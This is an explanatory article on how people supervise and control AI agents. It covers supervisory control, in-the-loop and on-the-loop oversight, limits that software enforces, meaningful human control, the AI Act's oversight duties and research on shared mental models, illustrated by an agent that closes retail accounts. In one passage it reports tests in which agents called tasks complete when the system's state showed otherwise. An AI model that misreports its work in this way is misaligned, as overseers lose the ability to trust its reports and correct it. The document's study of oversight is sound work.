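# Supervising AI Agents through Shared Mental Models and Explicit Commitments

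## What supervising an agent means, and how it differs from controlling it

An AI agent is a computer system that plans and takes actions through software tools to reach a goal a person gives it. Most current agents are built around a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. A chatbot built on such a model answers a question and leaves the person to act on the answer, whereas an agent sends the email, edits the file or deletes the record itself. The person who delegates the work, the agent's supervisor, still has to judge and correct that work, although the agent may take hundreds of steps before anyone checks.

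*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) defines human oversight as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override an automated system's behaviour. The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a main safeguard for high-risk systems. The definition covers both a clerk who has to sign every refund, and so can prevent a mistake, and an auditor who reads last month's log and can only find it. Two narrower terms help to distinguish these kinds of oversight. *Control* means determining or blocking an agent's actions before or while they happen, either through a technical limit or through a human decision on each action. *Supervision* means setting the terms of an agent's work, following it, judging it and correcting it, without deciding each action.

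### How an agent carries out a task

A language model on its own only produces text. To turn it into an agent, developers connect it to a program that can run a set of tools, such as a database query, a web search or a payment. The program sends the model the person's request, standing instructions and a description of each tool. The model then writes a plan or goes straight to a first step. When a step needs a tool, the model writes the tool's name and the values to use. The program runs the tool and adds the result to the text, and the model uses this longer text to write the next step. The cycle repeats until the model writes a final answer or the program reaches a preset limit.

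Suppose a retailer has 40,000 customers in its database, and in October a manager asks an agent to close the inactive accounts but doesn't define "inactive". The agent searches for accounts with no order in the past six months and finds 2,400. Of these, 300 belong to seasonal customers who buy only in December. The manager considers them good customers, but in the search results they look the same as people who have left. If nothing interrupts the run, the agent closes all the matching accounts and reports that it has closed 2,400 inactive accounts. The report is accurate by the agent's definition, but one in eight of the closed accounts belongs to a customer the manager would count as active.

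The query in this run is valid and every call succeeds, but the first search introduces a mistake that each later step carries forward. A person who checks only whether the steps worked will miss it. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a related difficulty with an agent that manages a researcher's correspondence. The agent declines meetings one at a time, each for a sensible reason, but over a week the refusals fall mostly on students who need supervision. That harm appears only in the pattern of refusals, whereas each of the retailer's 300 closures is wrong on its own, though recognizing this requires knowledge from outside the search results.

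### The five functions of a supervisor

Engineers studied this kind of work long before language models existed. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, came to it through space flight. Signals take minutes or hours to reach a distant spacecraft, so people on the ground cannot steer it moment by moment. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) recounts how Sheridan proposed dividing the intelligence between the people on the ground and the computers on board. He called the human role supervisory control. The name comes from the management of staff, in which a supervisor gives general directives, and subordinates turn them into detailed actions and report summaries of the results.

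Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, distinguish a strict sense of supervisory control from a loose one. In the strict sense, the computer acts on new information on its own, with only blanket authorisation from the person. In the loose sense, it only turns the person's commands into detailed instructions, or data into displays. A language-model agent that reads the result of one query and chooses the next call fits the strict sense.

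Their account gives the supervisor five functions in a cycle: planning, instructing, monitoring, intervening and learning. Sheridan later called the second one teaching, and the list has circulated since then as plan, teach, monitor, intervene and learn. Another version, on a page of HFES, the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, has six functions, because it separates the diagnosis of a problem from the intervention that follows. For the account closures the cycle looks like this:

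- **Plan.** The manager works out what the closures are for, which customers they should affect and what would count as a bad result.
- **Teach.** She puts this into the agent's instructions. "Inactive" might become "no order in 24 months", with an order to stop and ask if more than 500 accounts match.
- **Monitor.** While the agent works she looks at its plan, the number of matches and perhaps a few of the accounts, and makes small adjustments.
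- **Intervene.** She breaks into the run, to halt it or to take over, because 2,400 matches is far more than she expected.
- **Learn.** Afterwards she finds out about the December customers and changes her plan for the next clean-up.

Sheridan and Hennessy describe three loops that connect these functions and run at different speeds. The shortest is inside monitoring, where the person watches and adjusts. A longer one goes from intervening back to instructing, since someone who has stopped a machine has to tell it what to do next. The slowest goes from learning back to planning. The manager who only raises the threshold during the run uses the short loop. If she halts the agent and rewrites the definition of "inactive", she uses the middle one.

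Baum and colleagues divide an agent's run into specification, action and inspection. They assign Sheridan's functions of planning and teaching to specification, monitoring and intervening to action, and learning to inspection. They argue that supervision of agents is weakest at monitoring, because checking each action as it happens would defeat the purpose of delegating, and people lose focus during long watches. The useful work therefore has to happen before and after the action, in their view. The argument is philosophical and relies on older research about human vigilance, not on measurements of people supervising agents. Relying on inspection also has a drawback for the retailer, since whatever the manager learns then comes too late for the first 300 customers unless somebody can reopen their accounts.

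Another reason for caution in applying Sheridan's scheme to agents is that his supervisors looked after aircraft, power stations and chemical plants, where a temperature or an altitude has a set value and the person can see when the process leaves it. "Inactive" has no set value until the manager defines it, and she may not know that her definition is incomplete until a December customer appears in the list. An experienced employee might have known about the Christmas trade without being told, but the agent may not. Supervisor and agent therefore need what researchers call a shared mental model, which means that their understandings of the task agree well enough for each to predict what the other will do.

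Sheridan's phrase also joins the two words that more recent authors want to separate. His supervisor sets goals and reads reports but takes the controls as well.

### Dividing by timing and level

In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) object that laws and standards demand oversight and control of AI systems without making clear what either word requires. They draw on research about company boards, which describes control as the capacity to start, constrain or end an action, and oversight as watching over the activities of others without acting directly. For AI systems, they distinguish the two by timing and organisational level. Control is operational and takes place before or during an event, while oversight takes place afterwards or belongs to policy and governance. They use "supervision" for both, which is confusing for anyone who uses the word more narrowly.

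The criterion of level matters because some oversight happens before the agent runs. Suppose the board decides in January that it wants a quarterly report on every deletion an agent makes. That decision is oversight because it governs the operation from outside, even though it comes months before the run. A limit in the retailer's database that prevents more than 100 accounts from being closed in an hour is control.

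Manheim and Homewood then divide oversight according to how closely people take part and what the oversight can achieve. Red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour before release, is active and preventative. Anomaly detection is passive and preventative, since people step in only when an alarm goes off. Correcting wrong decisions afterwards, or letting customers appeal to a human, is remedial. Accident and near-miss reports don't fix the case they describe, but they can prevent the next one and warn other companies.

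The scheme does not fit its own definitions perfectly. Active oversight includes a person who monitors a running system and steps in, but by the timing criterion, anything operational that happens during the event should count as control. The proposed answer is that the person's monitoring triggers control. On this account, preventative oversight always needs some control to work through. This splits what feels like a single act, because noticing the wrong closures is oversight and stopping them is control.

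Manheim and Homewood also concede that the classification depends on where one draws the edge of the system. Their example is an automated production line with a human inspector at the end who rejects faulty goods. One can describe the line as the system and the inspector as its oversight, or describe both as one system with a human in the loop, without changing anything on the factory floor. They leave the choice to management but insist that it matters in practice, because it affects how the organisation documents and manages the arrangement.

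### Dividing by causal role

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, draw the line differently, by asking what would happen if the person did nothing. If the process could not produce a decision without her contribution, she is *in* the loop, and her role is constitutive. If the process produces decisions by default and she can prevent, change or override them, she is *on* the loop, and her role is corrective. They compare the constitutive role to a gate and the corrective role to a switch.

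Sheridan's well-known scale of automation has ten levels, from a computer that offers no help to one that ignores the operator entirely. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves. At level six, it gives the operator a limited time to veto the suggestion before carrying it out. Baum and Laux see this one step on the scale as a change of kind, because the operator's silence prevents the action at level five but lets it go through at level six.

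They distinguish oversight by timing only within the corrective role. In synchronous oversight, a person watches the process live and can step in at once. In asynchronous oversight, she reviews it periodically and changes how it behaves in future. In anticipatory oversight, she sets boundaries in advance and revises them as she sees results. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month study of people doing oversight work, classifies the periodic review it examined as asynchronous. It predicts that this form will become more common because it scales better as agents gain autonomy.

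Baum and Laux call someone an overseer only if that person is systematically prepared to monitor the process consciously and is in a position to intervene, so as to reduce the risks substantially. Being on the loop is therefore not enough, and someone in the loop who clicks "approve" on every decision without thinking is not overseeing anything. They argue that this distinction matters in EU law. Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation concerns decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a perfunctory human click seems to take a decision outside its wording. But Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people can oversee a high-risk system effectively, and a perfunctory click cannot satisfy that requirement.

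Much of the technical literature uses these terms differently. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) uses "human-in-the-loop" for an approach in which a person can review and steer an agent throughout its run. Its example is OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent that lets the user take over. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) uses the term for processes that the AI drives, with human input at selected points. Under Baum and Laux's definition, a user who can take over the browser but does not have to is on the loop. A product described as keeping "a human in the loop" therefore may or may not wait for that human.

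### Three arrangements for the account closures

If each closure waits for the manager's click, Manheim and Homewood would count the arrangement as control, since a human decision at the operational level precedes each action. For Baum and Laux, the manager is in the loop because no account closes without her click. The two views are compatible here, and the arrangement is control in the sense defined at the start. But it may not protect anyone. At ten seconds a click, 2,400 approvals take six hours and forty minutes, and if the screen shows only a customer number and the date of the last order, the manager will approve closing the December customers' accounts along with the rest.

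The company might settle for a single approval of the whole list. Baum and Laux's test then gives one answer for the batch and another for each closure. The manager is a gate for the batch, since nothing starts without her, but she is at most a switch for each closure after that. Baum and Laux make the same point with a self-driving car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes but picks its own route.

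Next, suppose the agent closes one account a second for forty minutes while the manager watches a screen with a stop button. If she sees the problem after five minutes, the agent has already closed 300 accounts, about 37 of them belonging to seasonal customers if these are spread evenly through the list. In this case the definitions differ. For Manheim and Homewood, watching is active oversight and pressing the button is control. For Baum and Laux, the whole activity is corrective and is the classic example of a human on the loop. It is human oversight in the full sense if the manager is prepared and has enough time to react.

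Separating watching from stopping makes an organisation examine how each could fail. Manheim and Homewood want companies to document, for every mechanism, the conditions under which it works and the ways it can go wrong. The causal view also has an advantage, because it recognises supervision that a record of interventions would miss. A manager who watches attentively and stops nothing has not changed any closure, but she would have resisted a bad one, so the number of closures she stops is a poor measure of her work.

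In the last arrangement the manager reads the log the next morning. For Manheim and Homewood, this is oversight after the event, and it is remedial if she can reopen the accounts. Baum and Laux call it asynchronous and say that such a correction is aimed at the system's future behaviour. Their description fits if the manager rewrites the definition of "inactive" for next time. It fits less well if she spends the morning reopening 300 accounts, because their scheme has no separate category for undoing a decision that has already taken effect. "Remedial" is the better term for that work, because what matters to those customers is having the decision undone.

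A small change in the software changes the classification again. If the agent marks accounts for closure in the evening and the closures take effect at noon the next day, the manager's morning review comes before they take effect. Baum and Laux treat this as live correction with a delay, because only the chance to intervene before the decision takes effect matters, regardless of how much time has passed. If the closures also need her signature before noon, she is back in the loop.

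The papers disagree most about limits that a person sets beforehand, such as a cap of 100 closures. For Manheim and Homewood, the cap is clearly technical control. Baum and Laux can count setting the cap as anticipatory involvement on the loop, provided that someone tailors it to the particular deployment and revises it based on results. The two descriptions are compatible, because the cap controls the agent and the manager who chooses and revises it is supervising. The table compares each paper's terms with those defined at the start.

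| Term as defined at the start | Manheim and Homewood | Baum and Laux |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight (control and supervision together) | "Supervision" | Human involvement, in or on the loop |
| Control by a technical limit | Technical control | No human role in the limit itself; setting and revising it can be anticipatory, on the loop |
| Control by a human decision on each action | Human control, "human in the loop" | Human-in-the-loop (constitutive) |
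| Supervision | "Oversight", with any live intervention counted as control | Human-on-the-loop (corrective); "human oversight" if the person is prepared and able to intervene |

### Why each depends on the other

A supervisor who can watch an agent but not intervene has no effect on the result. The manager may notice within seconds that 2,400 closures are too many, but if she can't stop the agent or reverse the closures, she can use what she noticed only in the next run. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) makes a similar point about agents that consult a person only after taking an irreversible action, calling the exchange "notification rather than control". Control also depends on supervision, because a technical limit can work without people only in situations its designers foresaw. A limit on the number of closures, for example, doesn't take into account which customers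 buy in December.

Approval has the same weakness when the person does not understand what she is approving. A manager who reads the plan "find inactive accounts, close them, report the number" will see nothing wrong with it, because the mistake is in the six-month period the agent wrote into its query. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* notes that, in general, someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the values of a single tool call. Adding a second approver may not help, because a manager who has also never heard of the seasonal customers will approve the same list. Manheim and Homewood distinguish this lack of understanding, which further review cannot fix, from the ordinary fallibility that makes reviewers overlook failures they could have recognised.

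Constant approving may also affect a person's judgment. Baum and Laux point out that someone who has to act for the process to run becomes part of it and may lose the distance needed to judge it. They do not rule out one person doing both, since often nobody else is available, but they recommend that someone outside the daily work look at the overall pattern. At the retailer, this could be a colleague from sales who never approves a closure and reads the monthly totals by customer type.

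As people gain experience with agents, they seem to move from approving each action beforehand to interrupting when needed. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*, Anthropic found that more experienced users of its coding agent let more actions through automatically but interrupted more often when something looked unusual. Anthropic was studying its own product, and the findings do not establish that the interruptions came at the right moments. The shift also doesn't make supervision easier. Baum and Laux cite an old finding that people who no longer take part in an automated process have to stay alert to it with less practice and less to keep them engaged.

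Even a well-prepared supervisor cannot supervise every step. If the closing tool permanently deletes records and finishes the list in four seconds, nobody can supervise that step as it happens, and only a limit set before the run can protect the December customers.

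## Deciding which limits to enforce and which choices to supervise

A limit can protect the December customers only if it exists before the run starts, so someone has to decide in advance which of the agent's actions to restrict. The retailer's manager can do this by listing everything the agent could do and sorting the actions into four groups: those the software makes impossible, those that wait for approval, those the agent takes under supervision, and those it may take freely.

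### Listing and sorting the actions

The list should start from what the agent's access allows, because its task is usually narrower. The task here is to close inactive accounts, but a login that can write to the customer database may also let the agent permanently delete records, change addresses or copy the customer list elsewhere. These actions should be listed even though nobody intends them.

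The manager also has to decide how much authority the task needs. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* describes a range from recommending an action, through taking reversible actions with approval, to changing things directly. The agent could list inactive accounts, mark them for closure or close them itself. If a list is enough, the manager can rule out most of the dangerous actions before sorting the rest into limits to enforce and choices to supervise.

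For each remaining action, the manager can ask whether anyone can state the limit exactly, since software cannot enforce it otherwise. "No permanent deletions" and "no more than 100 closures an hour" are exact enough, but "never close a good customer's account" is not. Limits are also easier to enforce when the agent uses structured calls than when it does the same job by clicking through a website made for staff. As *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* explains, a structured call names an operation and its values, so a program can check it before running it.

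Whether the company can undo the action matters just as much. Manheim and Homewood give the example of bank fraud, which banks sometimes catch only afterwards but in time to reverse the transaction. When a mistake is easy enough to repair, checking afterwards may suffice. The retailer can reopen a closed account but cannot recall an email telling 2,400 people that their accounts are gone.

Some systems, such as the one that controls fuel injection in a car engine, act too fast for anyone to step in, so people have to set their limits beforehand. Some harms, however, appear slowly. A seasonal customer whose account is mistakenly closed in October may not notice until December. That gives the retailer two months to repair the mistake, but nobody complains during that time, so the manager should not take a lack of complaints in October as a sign that the closures were right.

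Approval is useful only if the person giving it knows something the agent does not. The manager knows about the Christmas trade, so her judgment on the definition of "inactive" is valuable, but she may have little to add on the wording of a database query. Manheim and Homewood similarly argue that tests can check an agent's changes to complex software, but live human review means little when even the developers often don't understand the effects.

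Finally, approving every closure would take the manager more than six hours, and people who approve long lists tend to stop reading them. Checking a sample takes far less time. One in eight of the matching accounts is seasonal, so a random sample of 20 has about a 7 per cent chance, or (7/8)²⁰, of including no seasonal customer. With 50 accounts, the chance falls to roughly one in 800. The sample helps only if the screen shows each customer's past orders.

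For the account closures, the answers might lead to this sort:

| Action | Group | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently delete a record | Impossible | Exact limit, no way back, and the task doesn't need it |
| Copy customer data outside the company | Impossible | Exact limit, no way back |
| Close more than 100 accounts in an hour | Impossible | Exact limit that slows the run to a speed people can follow |
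| Settle the definition of "inactive" | Approval | The manager has the missing knowledge, and one decision governs every closure |
| Email the affected customers | Approval | Nobody can recall the message, but one person can check the text and the list |
| Close accounts under the approved definition | Supervision | The company can reopen them, and individual approval costs too much |
| Search, count and draft the report | Free | These actions change no customer's account |

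The same tool can appear in more than one group. Account closures are supervised up to 100 an hour and blocked beyond that. With that cap, the full list takes 24 hours, and a manager who checks the results after the first hour finds about a dozen wrong closures to reverse instead of 300.

Putting a choice in the "free" group also requires a reason. Manheim and Homewood accept that some uses of AI need neither oversight nor control, and suggest a text-based adventure game as an arguable example. They also warn that developers can easily call a product harmless without examining it. At the retailer, a search that is harmless by itself becomes risky if its results go straight into the closing tool without anyone checking the definition.

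The division between enforced limits and supervised choices can also go out of date without any change to the software. Manheim and Homewood describe a self-driving car whose safety depends on a passenger who can take over. That assumption fails once the car carries children. The retailer would face the same problem if it gave its agent the wholesale accounts, where closing one account might cut off a chain of shops.

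### What control requires

Manheim and Homewood explain why a company can't put everything in the "impossible" group, however dependable that group looks. Drawing on control theory, the branch of engineering behind thermostats and autopilots, they say that control requires a known system, sufficient feedback, and either limits defined beforehand or a person who judges in real time what is allowed. Technical control can suffice without people only if the designers have a formal description of every relevant system and every situation in which the limits must hold.

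Engineers can meet these conditions for a fuel pump. For other systems, they combine strict limits with human supervision. Automatic flight guidance may operate only within specified altitudes, speeds and weather conditions, and medical infusion pumps have set ranges for dose and flow, but staff still monitor both.

The account closures meet none of the three conditions. The system is not fully known, because customers' habits change and the agent may write a different query for the same request next month. The limit that matters, not closing good customers' accounts, has no exact definition. Feedback is also poor, because the database confirms each closure immediately but evidence that a closure was wrong may not arrive until December.

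Open-ended tasks often share these weaknesses, because people delegate them to avoid spelling out every case. Manheim and Homewood conclude that designing controls to limit failures will be impossible where the context changes or the scope of action is unconstrained. They make a possible exception for research that aims to build reliable models of the world and use them to prove claims about a system's behaviour.

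"Impossible" seems right for a guarantee against every failure but too strong for partial limits. The cap of 100 closures works whatever query the agent writes, because it only counts closures. It can't prevent a wrong closure, but it limits how many can happen before someone checks. Technical limits therefore work best for permissions and quantities, and deciding what "inactive" should mean is better left to people.

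Where the limit sits also matters, and Baum and colleagues distinguish three places. Alignment shapes how the agent responds to what people want. Internal containment restricts the agent from within its own decision process, for example by blocking certain tools. External containment surrounds it with barriers such as network limits and monitors. An instruction not to delete records relies on the model following it, whereas a login without permission to delete blocks the command even if the model issues it. But if that login still allows edits, the agent can overwrite every field with blanks, which for the customer amounts to deletion.

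### Why supervision can be meaningful at a distance

Most of the 2,400 closures end up under supervision, where no person decides on each one. In the debate about autonomous weapons, philosophers have studied whether anybody is really in charge of such decisions. Campaigners in that debate demanded "meaningful human control" but didn't explain in detail what it meant. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) set out to provide that explanation.

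Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that human presence is not enough for control. A person who presses a button whenever a light comes on takes part in the process but has too little information to direct it. Someone with more influence may still misjudge what the machine can do. They adapt a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, which holds that people control their actions if the process that leads to those actions responds to reasons and is their own. From this they derive two necessary conditions for human control over machines, called tracking and tracing.

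*Tracking* means that the system's behaviour responds to the relevant human reasons and facts, so that if these were different, the behaviour would change to match. One of their examples is an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies by the snow behind the wolves. It did well on its pictures, but it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. The retailer's agent has a similar fault. It responds to six months without an order, while the manager cares whether the customer has left. In October, the agent treats a customer who orders only in December the same way whether or not she has left, so it fails to track the manager's reason.

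*Tracing* means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and also understands that others may rightly hold her responsible for those effects. Suppose the engineer who set up the agent knows that it makes up a definition when nobody supplies one, but assumes the manager will check. The manager accepts responsibility for the closures but believes the agent can recognise seasonal customers. The condition fails because neither person has both kinds of understanding, even though both are competent and mean well.

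Neither condition requires the person to be near the action. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss the legal scholar Mark Roorda's argument that commanders can keep sufficient control of an autonomous weapon by following proper targeting procedures before they deploy it. His opponents insist on a human decision shortly before each attack. The two philosophers agree with Roorda in principle but doubt that present procedures give commanders the understanding that tracing requires. Their account allows control from a distance, but a company has to show that it has achieved it.

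They add that people can improve tracking by changing the surroundings as well as the machine. A self-driving car that handles cyclists badly may remain under control if it has a separate lane. Similarly, the retailer could add a database field that marks seasonal customers, which the agent's search could then respond to.

### Near and distant reasons

A system can respond perfectly to some of a person's reasons while missing others. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason‑responsiveness*, arrange reasons on a scale by how closely they bear on behaviour. Near reasons are simple and usually close in time, such as a driver's intention to steer right. Distant reasons are broader, such as the plan to get home safely and, further out, the traffic laws and norms of a society. One movement of the wheel can serve several reasons, as when a driver turns right to leave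 the motorway, get home and be rested for work.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio apply the scale to a 2016 crash. A Tesla Model S was driving on Autopilot when its sensors failed to recognise a lorry crossing the road. The car hit the lorry and the driver died. Autopilot required him to stay alert and ready to take over, and Tesla argued that he had not monitored the car properly despite several warnings.

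The driver was in control throughout if we consider only near reasons, because the car would have slowed if he had braked. But he also wanted to arrive alive, and the car was not built to respond to that reason when he did nothing. It could not detect the lorry or that he was not going to step in. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio suggest that it could have slowed down and stopped in the emergency lane after he failed to react to its warnings. Their analysis explains why a stop button does not prove that a person controls an agent. The button serves a near reason, and only if someone presses it.

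Baum and colleagues argue that agents widen the gap. Their correspondence agent responded to the near reasons for declining each meeting and missed the researcher's distant commitment to her students. A human assistant learns such commitments through training and conversation, but people cannot rely on an agent to do so. The person therefore has to write down her distant reasons before the agent starts.

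They call the resulting document a *normative agenda*. It states the purposes of the work, the boundaries of what the agent may do, the considerations it should weigh when no rule settles a case, and the conditions under which it must hand a decision back to a person. Most of the boundaries come from the manager's sorting. "We value customers who return every December" belongs among the considerations, because other reasons can outweigh it. For example, if a seasonal customer asks the shop to close her account, the shop should close it.

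Supporters of the theory disagree about which reasons a system must track. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can be under meaningful human control and still serve a bad goal. If the manager's bonus depends on the number of closures, an agent that closes as many as possible may track her reasons well. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, objects that the system must track normative reasons, meaning considerations that really count for or against an action, regardless of what motivates the person in charge.

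But if such reasons apply to everyone equally, as many consequentialist theories hold, then tracking them no longer shows whose control the system is under. Baum and colleagues answer that the reasons in an agenda come from a person's role. The manager has duties to the retailer's customers because she is responsible for their accounts, and a stranger with the same moral views does not. They accept that this works only where an identifiable person holds such a role. For the retailer, their answer means basing the agenda on the duties of the manager's job, not on this month's target.

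### The objection that this control is an illusion

Critics can reply that a company may have an agenda, a list of limits and a schedule of reviews while its agent behaves exactly as it would have without them. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) make a related criticism in *Humanwashing*. They compare the use of the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing, because it can make a system sound safe without saying what the human does or whether that has any effect. They also cite the researcher Ben Green, who argues that oversight policies can legitimise flawed government algorithms and let agencies avoid responsibility for the resulting harm.

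Wilson and colleagues argue that adding a person does not guarantee better results, citing a review by Vaccaro and others of more than a hundred studies. On average, people working with AI performed worse than the better of the two alone, with losses in tasks that involved making decisions and gains in tasks that involved creating something. The review covers people and AI doing a task together rather than a person supervising an agent from a distance, but it still undermines the assumption that a human contribution is an improvement by default.

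The objection therefore applies to approval at least as much as to supervision. Moving every action into the "approval" group would produce an impressive record of human decisions, but it would not give people more real control.

Baum and colleagues admit that their own proposal carries the same danger, since agendas and inspections can turn into "oversight theatre". They reply that an observer can tell serious oversight from ritual. In serious oversight, the agenda includes reasons that people can question, inspections cover the whole course of the agent's work, and the person in charge remains answerable for the outcome after the paperwork is complete. They claim only that these features make an illusion of oversight identifiable, not that they prevent one.

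This is a limited defence, but the tracking condition can strengthen it by adding a test that requires more than paperwork to pass. The retailer can run the agent on a copy of the database, add the sentence about December customers to the agenda and run it again. If the agent selects the same 2,400 accounts, the agenda is not guiding it. Someone can test the manager in a similar way by adding a few obviously wrong closures to the copy and seeing whether she catches them in her review.

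If an arrangement fails these tests, Baum and colleagues think the company should postpone the deployment rather than lower the standard. They consider the record so far sobering. The failures they cite from Shapira and colleagues' tests of running agents include agents that reported a task as complete when the system's state showed otherwise.

### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

European law also asks for more than a human presence. Article 14 of the AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI systems, in proportion to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use. As Baum and colleagues set out, the provider, meaning the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, must design it so that the people overseeing it can do several things. Among other abilities, they must be able to:

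- understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so that they can detect and address anomalies and unexpected performance;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure.

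Article 26 also requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and to take measures to ensure that staff use the system according to its instructions. A retailer that buys a high-risk agent therefore can't leave oversight entirely to the vendor, which must still supply a system that people can oversee.

The duties cover only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and a system that cleans up shop accounts probably isn't one. A 2026 amendment changed the dates when these duties take effect, so timetables based on the original 2024 text are out of date.

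None of the four abilities listed above requires a person to approve every action. Baum and colleagues therefore argue that limits and reasons written in advance are compatible with Article 14, provided that people can still step in during the run. This is their legal interpretation, and they leave two questions open. The first is whether deploying an agent that falls short of their standard would also break the law, which they think depends on the case. The second is whether writing a detailed agenda for a purchased agent could count as substantially modifying it. Under Article 25, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the duties of a provider.

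## What the supervisor and the agent must know about each other

A manager who has written down her limits and reasons still has to predict how the agent will act on them. In the account closures, she and the agent mean different things by "inactive", and neither notices. Psychologists have studied such misunderstandings between people since the early 1990s, and much of the advice on working with agents borrows from their research. The value of that advice depends partly on how strong the research is and how much of it still applies when one partner is a language model.

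### Shared mental models in human teams

A mental model is a person's working picture of how something behaves, used to explain it and predict what it will do next. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022), a review by Andrews and colleagues, stresses that mental models are simplified and often wrong in places. People leave out whatever they can do without, and they keep habits that work without knowing why. One of its examples is a person who presses a calculator's clear key many more times than necessary. The habit gives the right result every time, so the person never finds out that the extra presses aren't needed.

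Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse set out a version of the theory for teams in 1993. Researchers had noticed that members of expert teams often coordinate without speaking. The theory is that they have similar mental models, which let each member predict what the others need and will do. Lim and Klein (2006) summarise the argument that similar models should help most when time is short and people have little chance to talk. A manager is in that position if she has to keep track of as many as 100 closures an hour without discussing each one with the agent.

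The 1993 account has four parts: models of the equipment, the task, the team's interaction and its members (Narayanan and Feigh, *Impact of Team Models in Hierarchical Human-Agent Decision-Making Teams*, 2025). For the account closures, the equipment model covers what the closing tool does and whether anyone can reverse a closure. The task model covers what the closures are for and which customers they should affect. The interaction model covers who asks whom and when. The member model covers what the other side knows, tends to do and gets wrong. Later researchers often merge the four into a task model and a team model. Narayanan and Feigh point out that the team model is less stable because it changes with the people and the situation.

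The manager and the agent can share a model without knowing all the same things. She does not need to be able to write a database query, and the agent does not need her experience of the shop. Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026) say in *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* that partners may know different things and even disagree, as long as they understand those differences well enough to coordinate.

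Partners can also share a mistake. *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010) distinguishes similarity, how closely teammates' models match each other, from accuracy, how closely they match a correct model. Suppose a newly hired manager doesn't know about the Christmas trade and, like the agent, thinks that six months without an order means a customer has left. She and the agent would predict each other perfectly, and the agent would still close the accounts of 300 good customers. Agreement makes the work run smoothly, but someone has to check the shared beliefs against the facts about the customers.

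### The evidence from human teams

*The Influence Of Shared Mental Models On Team Process And Performance* (Mathieu, Goodwin and Heffner, 2000) reports an early test of the theory, in which 56 pairs of undergraduates flew missions in a computer combat simulation. Each student separately filled in a grid that compared concepts in pairs, and an algorithm measured how closely the partners' networks of concepts matched. Partners with more similar models, whether of the task or of the team, later worked together better and performed better. The quality of their teamwork statistically accounted for the whole link between similar models and performance.

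The link may have been weak. A second meta-analysis, *Measuring Shared Team Mental Models* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010), includes an unnamed study that is probably the same experiment, since it also covered 56 groups and used network analysis. The study found a correlation of 0.17 with teamwork and 0.14 with performance, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

Pooled results are somewhat stronger. *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork* combines 231 correlations from 65 studies and corrects them for errors of measurement:

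| What the studies measured | Correlation with teamwork | Correlation with performance |
|---|---|---|
| All forms of team knowledge together | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| Similar mental models | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Accurate mental models | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Divided knowledge, with awareness of who knows what | 0.62 | 0.44 |

The 0.38 that people sometimes quote as the effect of shared mental models also includes studies of how teams divide knowledge among their members. For similar models alone, the correlation is 0.30, which accounts for about 9 per cent of the difference in performance between teams. The result also varied with the measure of performance, from 0.37 where people rated the team to 0.25 where researchers used an objective measure, such as the number of targets destroyed. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus suggest that raters may give teams some credit for showing signs of shared knowledge.

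These correlations do not establish that similar mental models cause good teamwork. Working well together can also help people develop similar models, and DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus expect each to influence the other. So a company that gets its manager and its agent to agree on definitions cannot count on the average gains seen in teams with similar models.

The last row of the table seems the most useful for supervision. The agent can search 40,000 records in seconds, and the manager knows why some customers come back only in December. Making the two alike would waste this difference. It would help more if the agent's instructions said that the manager knows customers' habits, so that the agent asked her before interpreting a long gap between orders.

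*Measuring Shared Team Mental Models* pools 23 studies with 1,511 groups. When researchers used questionnaires with rating scales, the similarity of the answers had practically no correlation with teamwork (−0.05). When they used a network method that shows how a person connects one idea with another, the correlation was 0.31. Every method predicted performance to some degree, and DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus advise against fine comparisons because some of these figures come from very few studies. Still, the result gives a manager reason to doubt the value of asking an agent whether it has understood the task. She needs to find out whether it connects "no orders since April" with "has left".

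### What "shared" can mean when one partner is a model

All of these teams consisted of people, and some researchers object to extending the idea to machines. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a National Academies report by a US expert committee, describes the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman's argument that calling an AI system a teammate may mislead and disappoint its users. He prefers terms such as "supertool", which make clear that the system serves people's goals and that people stay in control. The committee defends the word "team" because the partners depend on each other for a result neither could produce alone, but says this does not make them equal in responsibility or authority.

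Whether an agent is called a teammate or a supertool makes little difference to supervision. The committee expects people and AI to do better together than apart only if the people can understand and predict the system's behaviour, trust it to the right degree, make accurate decisions with its input and control it in time. A manager needs to be able to do all of this with a supertool too.

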